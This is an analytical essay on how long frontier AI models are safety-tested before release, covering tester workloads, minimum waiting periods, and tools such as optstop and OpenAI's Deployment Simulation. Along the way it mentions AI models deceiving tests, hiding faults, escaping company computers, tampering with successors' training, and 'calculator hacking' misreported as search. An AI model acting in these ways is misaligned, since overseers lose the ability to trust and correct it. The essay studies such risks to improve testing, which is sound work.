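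Automation is a fair answer for tests that software can run and grade, but the critics were mainly worried about work that needs custom data, retraining and outside experts. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* notes that the safety report for the newer o3-mini gave a fine-tuning result on a biological task only for the older GPT-4o.

Testing an earlier checkpoint lets testers start sooner, which gives them more days without moving the release date. But a former member of OpenAI's technical staff called it "bad practice to release a model which is different from the one you evaluated". Charnock and colleagues warn that a long testing window can create the same mismatch between the tested and released models. The developer has to choose between a brief test of the final version and a longer test of an earlier one, unless it can show that the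 two versions behave alike.

The reported answers don't include tester hours, and the number of days is a poor substitute. In the worked example, each candidate still gets 1,200 hours when the window is shortened from four weeks to two, but only 360 when it is shortened from two weeks to three working days. Outsiders who know only the dates can't tell whether a developer's shorter window reduced the tester hours.

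### The cost of delay

Delay costs a developer revenue and deprives users of the benefits of a better model, some of which concern safety. A model that is good at finding flaws in software can help defenders fix them before attackers use them, which is one of the reasons OpenAI gives for releasing its strongest cyber models.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, argued in July 2026 that delaying release could itself be dangerous. Its note *Beware delaying public deployment* is about the gap between the models a company uses internally and those the public can use.

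The argument is that people need to intervene before a company hands its research to a misaligned model, rather than wait until public release. A company might use a new model internally to help build a more capable successor, and then release the successor. If the successor is able to take over and has the goal of doing so, the catastrophe happens after the release, but the model that did the research may have determined that goal. By the time testers examine the successor, it may be capable of hiding its faults, outmanoeuvring the people deciding on its release, or escaping from the company's computers. Commercial and international rivalry would also make a very useful model hard to hold back.

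Delaying only the public release does not change that earlier step, and it has drawbacks. The public and most officials see older technology and underestimate what is coming. Power becomes concentrated in the few organisations with access to the newest models, and outside safety researchers have to work without them. By the note's estimate, sharing a model with selected partners provides only a small part of what a full release would.

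If a developer completes a candidate every two weeks and releases each one 16 weeks later, Little's law gives an average of 0.5 × 16 = 8 candidates that are available inside the company but not outside it. Cutting the delay to four weeks reduces the average to two.

Safeguards inside companies may also be weaker. *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Alan Chan and Sam Manning, research fellows who have written with senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, as saying that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed". If so, delaying a public release leaves the model running where safeguards are weakest.

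In the note, the AI Futures Project makes its case tentatively and acknowledges several arguments for delay. Delay probably reduces the risk of catastrophic misuse in the short term, though its effect over the next one to five years is less clear. Public release also lets competitors use a model for their own AI research or train on its outputs, which the project calls "plausibly the biggest downside". And delaying public release might be a step towards delaying internal use as well. The note's main example is Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which the company had been using internally since 24 February 2026 and had not released to the public about four months later. The AI Futures Project thought an early release would have been better, because it did not believe the model posed a significant risk of global catastrophe.

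The recommendation is to delay public release only if the developer also slows development and internal use. A developer could meet that condition by testing a model before its own staff use it, and *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a minimum wait of that kind. The argument is against long delays to public release, not testing as such, when a developer's internal work continues as usual. Such a developer could close the gap between its internal work and its public releases by shortening the tests or slowing the internal work.

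### What to do with unfinished tests

If tests are incomplete on the release date, decision-makers can release the model as planned, release it with stricter safeguards, limit who gets access, or delay the release.

Releasing as planned is easiest to defend for a small update to a model that testers already know well. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* says the company's policy required comprehensive evaluations only when a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to have had them. If the new model is a large step forward, earlier test results are a poor guide to it.

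A developer that doesn't yet have a test result can keep its release date by assuming the worst and applying stricter safeguards. Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, reported that in December 2025 OpenAI began planning as though new models could pose a "high" risk. Stricter safeguards can inconvenience legitimate users. OpenAI warned that the safeguards on its Astra model would sometimes interrupt harmless work, including work with no obvious connection to cyber security.

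Limiting access reduces the number of people who could misuse a fault that testers missed. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page account of Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected technology partners, through its Project Glasswing programme (*The Deferral Trap*, 2026). OpenAI planned a similar limited preview for GPT-5.6, according to The Information. Developers don't always make this choice themselves. The AI Futures Project attributes the GPT-5.6 restriction to the US government.

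OpenAI used several of these options in turn for Astra. On 7 August 2026, before the company had decided whether the model was at the Critical level, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced more testing and a pause in internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. The company also delayed parts of the model's development and release. By 1 September it had placed Astra at the Critical level and judged the new safeguards sufficient. It released the model two days later (OpenAI's *Safety overview*, 2026), at first limiting the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. The delay lasted 27 days from the first announcement to the release. It covered some internal work as well as the public release, so it partly met the AI Futures Project's condition.

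A developer that releases first may intend to finish the tests afterwards, but it can keep up only if the team has enough hours to finish before the next candidate arrives. With a one-week window and 1,000-hour evaluations, the 600-hour team does 600 hours before release and the other 400 in the following week, so it is free in time for the next candidate. With 1,500-hour evaluations, the backlog again grows by 150 hours a week, and it now consists of tests on models that people are already using.

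### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's launch of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 is the best-documented release of a model with an open question about its capability. Anthropic's policy at the time set out AI Safety Levels, each with its own protections. Level 3, or ASL-3, covered models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific or technical education obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

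Claude Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some tests related to such weapons. Some outside red-teamers reported that it performed differently in kind from any model they had tested before. Anthropic released the model with ASL-3 protections while still evaluating whether it needed them.

Anthropic said it had "not determined" whether Claude Opus 4 required ASL-3 but "could not rule out the need". It did conclude that the model did not need ASL-4. It said that such evaluations are inherently difficult and that "as models approach our thresholds of concern, it takes longer to determine their status". It did not blame a shortage of testers or a release date.

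If evaluations take longest for the models closest to a threshold, a fixed testing window cuts the most work from the evaluations whose results are most uncertain.

Anthropic called its stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 precautionary, and *Activating ASL3 protections* presents them as something the policy "allows". But according to the same announcement, the policy required stronger protections both for a model that had reached a threshold and for one that the company had "not yet determined" to be sufficiently far below it. Read literally, the second condition applied to Claude Opus 4, so the protections were compulsory. The rule reverses the usual burden of proof, because a developer that has not finished testing must act as though the model might have reached the threshold.

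Keeping the date in this way took preparation. After launching Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had decided to have ASL-3 protections ready for its next most advanced model, whether or not it turned out to need them. A company that starts building safeguards when its testers run out of time will miss the date anyway. The protections were also narrow, since the real-time classifiers initially covered only biological weapons and would not have reduced the risk left by an unfinished test in another area.

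Anthropic reserved the right to relax the protections if further evaluation showed that the model was below the threshold. In August 2025, the company released Claude Opus 4.1 under ASL-3, again "as a precautionary measure".

### When no finding counts as safe

The main objection to shortening tests is that people will conclude a model is safe because testing found nothing wrong. A report that lists no serious faults can look the same after 600 hours as after 1,200, so the missing hours are not visible in the way a queue is, where anyone can count the candidates.

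A clean result is more reassuring when the testers were more likely to find a fault if there was one. Suppose one candidate in ten has a serious fault. If it is the easy kind from the earlier calculation, a clean result after 600 hours lowers the chance that the candidate has the fault from 10 per cent to 2.7 per cent, and a clean result after 1,200 hours lowers it to 0.7 per cent, so the shorter test leaves almost four times the risk. For the hard kind, the figures are 8.8 and 7.8 per cent. Neither test reveals much about the hard fault, so treating a clean result from either as clearance is a mistake.

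Clean results may be even less informative for more capable models. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in 2026 that such models are better at deceiving tests and may therefore "appear aligned while having serious problems that go undetected" (quoted in Klain 2026, *Death by a Thousand Prompts*). This weakens the case for short tests, but it doesn't clearly support long ones, because repeating a test that a model can deceive won't expose the deception. Amodei instead proposed a much broader range of evaluations, checked against analysis of the model's internal workings, and he thought developers could make a lot of progress on this in one to two years.

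The objection also concerns incentives, because a developer that tests less will find fewer reasons to delay if decision-makers treat an unfinished test as a pass. A rule like Anthropic's discourages this by requiring stricter safeguards when a test is unfinished, but it works only if the developer admits that the test is unfinished. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, made a similar point about OpenAI's commitment to test specially fine-tuned versions of its models, saying that if the company was not following through, "the public deserves to know". A developer could meet much of this concern by publishing, next to each result, the red-team hours it had planned, the hours its testers worked, and the planned tests they did not run.

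## The case for a minimum testing period

A developer that fixes its release date also decides how much testing to give up to meet it. A minimum testing period limits that choice by requiring a set number of days to pass before the developer sells a model or, in the newer proposals, before its own researchers use it.

The 20-business-day standard in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* concerns sales, while the newer proposals concern recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build their successors. In November 2026, Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed a "waiting period" for this and committed Anthropic to a shorter version. Earlier that month, Anna Wang, who posts as annawang, had proposed a wait for safety testing before any other internal use. A California bill, SB 27, contains a similar rule. Lifland, Halstead and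 colleagues, who advised one of the bill's sponsors, describe the rule in *Analyzing SB 27* (2026).

| Rule | Length | What the developer may not do | When the clock starts | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's proposed law | 60 to 90 days at first | Use the model to improve future frontier models | End of training | A qualified agency could lengthen it |
| Anthropic's commitment | 14 days | Use the model in research on improving future models' capabilities | End of training | Anthropic, which calls it an experiment |
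| Wang's proposal | 10 days, possibly rising to 90 | Use the checkpoint internally, except to test its safety or train it further | When an auditor receives the checkpoint's hash | The auditor could exempt one named checkpoint in an emergency |
| SB 27 | Not yet set | Use the model internally to automate frontier AI research, or use its output to improve such research | Last change to the weights | A state agency could add other limits from July 2027 |

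Only Wang's rule makes safety testing the purpose of the wait. Amodei's rule is a speed limit, and a company could comply with it without doing any testing. His essay covers testing under separate principles, which Lifland (2026) quotes in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Under those principles, companies would have to assess risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and government agencies or licensed outsiders would have to test the model.

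### How binding the EU standard is

The 20 days come from Appendix 3.4 of the code. As quoted in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, it calls at least 20 business days "appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods". "Most" leaves room for shorter evaluations, and "appropriate" is weaker than a ban on selling the model before day 20. AEF-1, another standard from 2025, similarly calls at least 20 business days "often necessary" for substantially novel systems.

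The code is also voluntary. Signing it is one way for a company to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act, but the European Commission warns that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The full assessment has to come before the model goes on the market, but a company can reuse the parts of an earlier assessment that still fit the new model, and the quicker checks during development don't have to meet the same standards. In a statement published with the Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the people who led its drafting said they had assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would be subject to these obligations.

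A company that allowed ten days to test a major new model would probably have to explain itself to the EU's AI Office, but it would not automatically have broken a rule. The deadline for the full assessment also does not stop the company's own staff from using the model in the meantime.

### Why a fixed number of days helps testers

If a developer has to wait anyway, shortening a test saves no time. Under a 60-day rule, a manager who cuts an evaluation from six weeks to one doesn't release the model any sooner, so the testers don't have to persuade anyone that the other five weeks are worth a delay.

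A minimum testing period also keeps competitors in the same order. If one company finishes training two weeks before its rival and both wait 60 days, the first is still two weeks ahead, and neither gains by being less careful. This is the best argument for making the rule compulsory, since a company that slows down alone risks losing customers to one that doesn't. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei warned that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, and argued for slowing the growth of capabilities so that work on preventing harm can keep up.

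Some tests take a certain amount of time no matter how many testers work on them. Fifteen testers can't find out in a week how a model behaves over a month-long project. Wang points out that more capable models may have problems that are hard to bring out in a short period, such as faults that appear only in long tasks, in models with memory, or when many copies work together. She therefore suggests that the minimum testing period might need to get longer over time.

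An outsider can also check two dates more easily than the quality of a test. But a company can satisfy the rule by letting time pass, and the minimum may become the usual length. A developer that would have tested for 90 days has a commercial reason to stop at 60 if its rivals do.

The rule is fair only among the companies it covers. Anthropic's 14-day period applies only to Anthropic. Amodei hopes rivals will copy such practices, and says that when recruits join because of one, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. A US law would cover the other American developers but not Chinese ones. Amodei rejects a general pause partly because he fears authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and would therefore probably need an international agreement.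 Sixty days of testing is a much smaller demand, but delaying every model still uses up some of that lead.

Amodei's proposal covers models with "significantly greater" capabilities, so a company might try to avoid it by advancing in steps that are each too small to count. Wang's version makes this difficult because it compares each new model with the last one that completed its wait. If the threshold were a 10 per cent improvement and each model were 3 per cent better than the one before, the fourth new model would be covered. The company would first judge for itself whether a model was covered, and would pay a penalty if that judgement later turned out to be wrong.

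SB 27 avoids that judgement by setting a threshold of 10²⁵ operations for the computation used in training. Lifland and colleagues think this leaves a serious gap. Training methods are improving so fast that a new model just under the threshold can probably beat the larger, months-old models that the rule would let researchers use.

### Claude Mythos

Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos in 2026 shows that a leading company can hold back a model for months despite competition and without a law requiring it. The delay, which *Beware delaying public deployment* criticised, lasted at least four months, longer than any wait in the table. But Anthropic chose the length of the delay itself, and its rivals did not have to match it.

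The company also used the model internally while withholding it from the public, which is the reverse of what Amodei and Wang propose. In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton uses a METR chart that dates each Anthropic model from the day most employees could use it. Brinton calculates that from late February until late September, Anthropic's best internal model averaged about five points higher than its best public one on the chart's capability index.

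Under Wang's rule with a 60-day wait, if Anthropic had filed the hash on 24 February, when internal use began, its staff could only have safety-tested Mythos or trained it further until 25 April. That is 18 days after the preview for selected partners. Her rule restricts internal use, so partners could have had the model before most of Anthropic's researchers, although she notes that a wait could also cover external release.

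Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would require 90 days of public release before a model may help build its successor. He would let a company take the time it needs to prepare safeguards before the release, and would accept a public version that refuses to do advanced AI research. He argues that if a company's monitors can't catch a member of the public getting help with a weapon, they can't catch a group of AI agents tampering with the next model's training either. Brinton similarly wants companies to use only publicly released models in their research.

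This is persuasive about monitoring but less so about misuse. A public model has to withstand determined strangers who want to build weapons, while a company can choose which employees use an internal one, so a model can be unfit for release for reasons that matter much less inside the company. Patel's amendment would also create a long wait. If safeguards took four weeks to prepare, a model would reach the company's researchers after 118 days, and a developer with a new candidate every two weeks would have an average of 0.5 × 16.9 = 8.4 candidates waiting. But the amendment would not leave the public with older technology than the company's researchers, as delaying only public release would.

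### Waiting as a pure delay

Queueing theorists would treat a fixed wait as a pure delay. Every candidate starts its own clock on arrival and leaves when the time is up, without needing a tester to be free. The time in system is the same for all of them, so Little's law gives the average number held at once:

L = λD,

where D is the length of the wait in weeks. With one candidate every two weeks, a 14-day wait holds 0.5 × 2 = 1 candidate on average. A 60-day wait holds 4.3 and a 90-day wait 6.4.

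These averages are the same whether candidates arrive evenly or in clusters. After the first wait, candidates also leave testing as often as they enter it. A developer that released a model every two weeks can keep doing so, but each model will be 60 days older at release than it would have been.

The testers' queue differs because the wait ends on schedule, whether or not they have finished. The table shows the share of late candidates for the 600-hour team under the M/M/1 formula, e^(−D/W), first with evaluations averaging 800 hours and then 1,080 hours.

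| Minimum wait | Average number held (L) | Unfinished at the end, 800 hours | Unfinished at the end, 1,080 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 0.7 | 70% | 92% |
| 14 days | 1 | 61% | 89% |
| 20 business days | 2 | 37% | 80% |
| 60 days | 4.3 | 12% | 62% |
| 90 days | 6.4 | 4% | 49% |

The team usually finishes 800-hour evaluations within 60 days. When evaluations take 1,080 hours, the team still hasn't finished testing almost half the candidates after 90 days. At 1,500 hours, the backlog keeps growing. If the team tests candidates in order of arrival, then after about 34 weeks each new candidate will have to wait 60 days for its turn. From then on, a candidate can complete a 60-day minimum testing period before anyone starts testing it.

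A longer wait can't solve this problem, because the team still has at most 1,200 hours per candidate on average. A legislature that wants both time and effort would also have to require a minimum number of red-team hours or a completed list of tests.

Suppose, then, that a candidate may leave only when its wait is over and its tests are complete. If it is still unfinished after D weeks, it needs another W weeks on average, because the time in system is memoryless in this model. The average total is

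D + W × e^(−D/W).

If a release must both wait 60 days and finish testing, the delay is 9.0 weeks for 800-hour evaluations, compared with 8.6 weeks for the wait alone. For 1,080-hour evaluations, the delay is 19.8 weeks, compared with 18 weeks for the tests alone. When a team is overloaded, then, almost all of the delay comes from the requirement to finish testing, and the minimum period adds little.

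That requirement also brings back the pressure to shorten tests. Once the 60 days are up, every further week of testing postpones the release, so the manager has the same reason as before to cut testing short. The minimum protects testers only if they can usually finish within it, so a developer needs enough staff to make that possible.

### When the model changes during the wait

A long wait, like a long testing window, gives engineers time to change the model that the testers are examining. Wang therefore requires the developer to file a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a checkpoint's exact weights. Changing the weights changes the hash, so an auditor can confirm that the version in use is the one that completed the waiting period. The developer may keep training the model during the wait, but the new version needs its own hash and waiting period. SB 27 has much the same effect,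 because its waiting period starts from the last change to the weights.

annawang considered stopping the training of the next checkpoint too, and decided against it. Developers would submit fewer checkpoints for testing if each one held up their work, and improvements in training methods would pile up and then arrive all at once.

Under her rule, a developer can file checkpoints throughout training, which increases the number waiting. If it files one a week and each waits 60 days, an average of 8.6 checkpoints are waiting at any time, even if they all belong to one model. The 600-hour team could give each no more than 600 hours. It would have to concentrate on a few and assume that the others behave like them, an assumption the hash was meant to make unnecessary.

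Exact matching also means that repairs lengthen the wait. Suppose each version has a one-in-four chance of showing a fault on day 30, and that fixing it restarts the 60-day clock. Even if repairs are instant, the average wait rises from 60 to 70 days, and the average number held rises from 4.3 to 5. If testers find a fault on day 55, the developer must choose between fixing the weights and waiting another 60 days, or putting a filter around the model, which leaves the hash unchanged. The filter may be a good safeguard, but it may also hide a fault that retraining would have removed.

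Wang mentions a looser option, in which the testing period starts from an earlier checkpoint that is "sufficiently similar" to the final one. This lets developers make small repairs without restarting the wait. But someone has to decide what is similar enough, and retraining that looks minor can change a model's behaviour in ways its developers didn't intend. A workable compromise might let the auditor accept a shorter wait after a narrow fix if testers repeat the tests the fix could have affected.

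### How much a wait would slow AI development

Many of Amodei's critics object that his waiting period is too short. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests the waiting period in the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model, which simulates how fast AI improves as it takes over more of the research on its successors. A 60-day wait delayed artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37.

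Their main assumption is that researchers keep working during each wait, using the best model the company has already deployed, which is only slightly behind the new one. If the new model would make research 20 per cent faster, the work done during a 60-day wait would have taken 50 days with it, so the wait delays research by ten days. If the new model would double the speed, the delay is 30 days. The total delay therefore depends on how many generations of models there are and how much each one speeds up research.

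Lifland, whose group built the takeoff model, gives similar figures for earlier milestones. He estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. He assumes the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement, which he calls generous. Amodei's wording covers only significant advances, so the true delay could be shorter. In the takeoff model, delaying one large training run by six weeks while research continues would set dangerous capabilities back by only two or three days.

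All these figures come from a forecast that relies heavily on judgement. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) describes how the group estimates how much AI already speeds up software engineers, then extrapolates to the point where a company would sooner lose its engineers than its AI. The forecast also depends on how quickly AI gets better at telling real research gains from misleading ones. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) built a variant in which this skill improves much more slowly, and the date at which AI outperforms top experts moved from June 2027 to February 2029. That 20-month shift is almost five times the delay that Gould and Bostock attribute to a 60-day wait. Lifland describes his estimates as highly uncertain.

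Amodei's September essay argued that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that his waiting period would not provide that time. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is harsher about the 14-day commitment. He compares it to a driver near the edge of the Grand Canyon in thick fog who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85, when the only sensible thing is to stop. He supposes that there may be six more generations of Claude once self-improvement takes off. At 14 days each, the waits would total 84 days, and the lost research time would be less.

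Testers would get 60 days with every new model, and the company would reach its most distant goal about four months later. That small delay suits anyone who mainly wants better testing, but those who want to slow the race itself need a stronger measure. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) compare waiting periods with a limit on the share of computing power that a company may spend on improving its models' capabilities. They rate the limit as about equally good or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two, because the limit slows research immediately and the wait has more effect later.

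A limit on research computing could also relieve the testers directly, since slower research should produce fewer candidates. If it reduced submissions from one every two weeks to one every three, the 600-hour team could spend up to 1,800 hours on each candidate instead of 1,200.

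## The case for faster tests

A developer that doesn't want to slow its research can try to complete more evaluation each week by automating some of the work, stopping tests that have already produced a clear result, and testing minor updates less.

### What automation does to the queue

In the worked example, candidates that need 800 hours take four weeks on average. Suppose software takes over half of each evaluation and does it ten times as fast. Those 400 hours become 40, so a candidate needs 440 hours in all and occupies the team for 0.73 weeks. Utilisation falls from 67 to 37 per cent, and

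W = 0.73/(1 − 0.37) = 1.2 weeks.

The work per candidate falls by 45 per cent, but the average time in the system falls by 71 per cent. The share of candidates that miss a four-week deadline drops from 37 per cent to 3 per cent. To get the same average time by hiring, the developer would need 27 testers instead of 15.

Making the software even faster would achieve little. If the automated half took no time, the average would be one week, because people still have to do the other 400 hours. Automating three-quarters of the evaluation at the original tenfold speed would reduce the average to about 0.6 weeks.

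The developer could also use the 360 hours it saves on each candidate for testing it previously had no time to do. Candidates would still average four weeks in testing. The extra hours would allow time for much of the custom data, retraining and outside expertise that concerned OpenAI's critics in 2025, but only if the developer keeps the same release date.

### Stopping a test once the answer is clear

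Automated tests usually repeat each task several times because a model's answers vary from run to run. Evaluators normally choose the number of repetitions in advance, so a test may keep repeating a task whose result is already precise while a harder one runs out of budget. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, released optstop, a free tool that determines when to stop a test while it is running.

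optstop estimates how well a model performs, for example the share of tasks it solves. With each estimate comes a credible interval, a range that probably contains the true figure. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, describes the procedure:

1. The evaluator sorts the tasks into groups, usually by model and type of task, puts them in random order and decides how precise the results must be. In Pilditch's experiments the target was a 97 per cent interval less than 5 percentage points wide.
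2. After each batch of trials, optstop recalculates the interval for every task and for the group. The group estimate pools information across tasks but allows some to be harder than others.
3. When an interval is narrow enough, optstop stops repeating that task, or stops the whole group.
4. If an interval is still too wide but has almost ceased to narrow, optstop stops anyway, because more trials would add little.
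5. If neither rule applies, the test runs to its planned end.

Stopping early is most dangerous when a model rarely succeeds, because a single success at a dangerous task may be what the testers are looking for. When the estimated success rate is below 1 per cent, optstop therefore multiplies the width of the interval by five before comparing it with the target. In a simplified calculation, an evaluator who starts with no view of the success rate and sees only failures would meet the ordinary target after about 70 trials and the stricter one after about 350. A model that succeeds once in 200 attempts would have a 70 per cent chance of getting through 70 trials without a success, and a 17 per cent chance of getting through 350.

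Pilditch tried optstop in nine settings, combining three kinds of scoring with low, medium and high performance. Each test had about 200 tasks repeated ten times, and ran to the end while optstop recorded when it would have stopped. Stopping then would have saved between 57 and 97 per cent of the trials, and 81 per cent on average. The saving was smaller for pass/fail tests than for tests scored on a continuous scale (73 per cent against 95), because a pass or a fail carries less information than a precise score.

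Stopping early changed the score by 0.006 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and by 0.022 at most. Pilditch found no meaningful bias across all nine settings combined, but in three of them the evidence was too weak to show that the short and full tests were equivalent. The intervals can also be too narrow. In a simulation of pass/fail tests, intervals that should have contained the true value 94 per cent of the time did so only about 80 per cent of the time. That matters little for ranking two chatbots, but a developer whose model scores just below a danger threshold shouldn't rely on the edge of such an interval.

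These were public benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics and writing, not tests of dangerous capabilities. The lowest success rate was about 5 per cent, so the safeguard for rare successes was never triggered and Pilditch had to check it separately. Ten repetitions also leave many trials to cut. An evaluator who can run a long agent test only three times will save fewer trials, although AISI's *Optimal stopping* points out that cutting even a few expensive ones is worthwhile. AISI suggests that evaluators try the tool on finished tests first, then run it alongside a full test before allowing it to stop anything.

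optstop saves computing, so it shortens the queue of candidates only if the testers spend time running trials or waiting for them. If that takes up 200 of the 800 hours and optstop removes 81 per cent of it, an evaluation needs 638 hours and the average time in system falls from 4 weeks to 2.3.

### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's Deployment Simulation, announced in June 2026, automatically estimates how often a candidate model will misbehave in ordinary use, which testers could hardly do by hand. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) describes the method. OpenAI takes a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations from users who let the company use their data to improve its models, and removes identifying details. It cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages and has the candidate write the next reply.

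An automated audit then searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. The researchers settle on fixed instructions for AI graders, which measure how often each kind occurs. Those rates become the forecast. After release, the same graders examine real conversations with the new model so the researchers can check how accurate the forecast was.

Williams and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, tracking 20 kinds of misbehaviour. When the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 84 per cent of the time. OpenAI's existing tests, built from prompts that had caused trouble before, cover only some of these categories. In those categories, the simulation was right 92 per cent of the time and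 the existing tests 54 per cent, little better than chance.

Predicting the rate of misbehavior is harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5 times, so if the real rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 7. But for GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one. The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories. The rate changed substantially in 11 categories, and the simulation was closer in 8 of those. Developers most need to know about the categories with substantial changes, though nobody can tell beforehand which they will be.

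The worst miss involved "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the product, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Still, when they later simulated the release of GPT-5.1, where calculator hacking first appeared, they found that the audit would have caught it in advance. This is encouraging, but it is evidence from only one fairly common behaviour.

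Coding agents are harder to simulate because they change files and call other services, and letting an unreleased model do that for real could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. OpenAI instead had a second model imitate the tools' responses. At first, a model trying to tell real runs from simulated ones mistook the simulated run for the real one only 11.6 per cent of the time. When the second model also had access to the original run, the code as it stood at the time, and records of past responses, the figure rose to 49.5 per cent, about what guessing would produce.

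The method can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. OpenAI therefore describes the method as a complement to red-teaming. Once engineers have built it, a busy team can improve coverage with more computing rather than more manual work. Testers can leave common misbehaviour to the simulation and concentrate on rare, severe harm.

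### Lighter tests for minor updates

Triage means sorting candidates by how much testing they need. Suppose half the candidates in the worked example are minor updates that need only 200 hours, and the rest still get 800. If test lengths within each group vary as they do in the M/M/1 model, the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula gives an average of 1.6 weeks in the system instead of 4. The major candidates still get 800 hours but finish in 2.1 weeks, because the tests ahead of them are shorter.

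Developers already treat some releases as updates. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* introduces GPT-5.2 with safety measures that are "largely the same" as those for the two models before it. An update can still get many tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), for example, covers jailbreaks, health advice, hallucinations and deception, among other things.

The European Commission's code formalizes triage for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference must have been through the full risk assessment or on sale before the code came out. A new model qualifies for a given risk if the developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm, if it scores no higher than the reference on quick benchmarks of general and dangerous capabilities, and if no known difference between the two would materially raise the risk. The developer must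 leave a safety margin for measurement error but may disregard small gains in capability that don't materially raise the risk.

The exemption only removes the need for outside evaluators, before and after release, and for updates to the model's safety report every six months. The developer must still run its own evaluations, so the exemption shortens the outside evaluators' queue more than the developer's. It also suits cheaper or smaller versions better than upgrades, which developers usually release because they score higher.

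A version name is a poor basis for triage. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 calls the model an upgrade to Claude Opus 5, yet Opus 5.5 matched or beat Claude Mythos 5.1, from the line that Anthropic had at first kept from the public, on every cyber evaluation in the card. Calculator hacking also appeared in what looked like a minor release. A developer could instead run the quick automated tests on every candidate and use the scores to decide which need fuller testing, much as the EU code requires. This works for known capabilities, but a new kind of misbehaviour may not affect a benchmark score.

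Giving a minor update the full 800-hour evaluation by mistake wastes 600 hours, or one week of the team's time. Giving a major update the 200-hour evaluation is worse, because testers are more likely to miss a fault. If they have an even chance of finding a fault in any 300 hours, as with the easier kind in the earlier calculation, they miss it 63 per cent of the time in 200 hours and 16 per cent of the time in 800, a fourfold difference.

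This second mistake adds little work to the queue. If one in ten of the lightly tested candidates later needs a full evaluation, the extra work comes to 20 hours a week, while triage saves 150. The mistake mainly affects the people who use an under-tested model or are harmed by it.

Under the EU code, if a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or do the work it skipped. Several updates may depend on the same reference model, so losing it could send all of them back to the testers at about the same time.

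### Tests that keep growing

Faster testing helps only if the amount of testing doesn't grow as quickly, and capable agents need longer tests. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that an agent's measured ability depends on how much computing the test allows. According to The Decoder, the computing an agent needs for a task rises with the time a human expert would take to do it. Some evaluations now use hundreds of millions of tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. AISI has warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026).

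If the 800-hour evaluation in the worked example grows by 25 per cent, to 1,000 hours, utilisation rises from 67 to 83 per cent and

W = 1.67/(1 − 0.83) = 10 weeks.

Two-thirds of candidates then miss the four-week deadline. Supporters of automation would say this is a reason to automate early. If the half-automated evaluation grows by the same 25 per cent, from 440 hours to 550, the average time per candidate rises only from 1.2 weeks to 1.7. The evaluation would have to grow by 82 per cent before candidates again took four weeks on average.

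Evaluators can also look for the point where longer runs stop being worth the money. AISI divides the cost of all attempts by the number of successes. With a very small budget, the cost per success is high because the agent rarely succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then should rise again once the extra money mostly prolongs attempts that have already gone wrong. The budget with the lowest cost per success is sensible for a benchmark. A safety test may need a larger one, since a government or a rich criminal group might pay more than the minimum for one successful attack.

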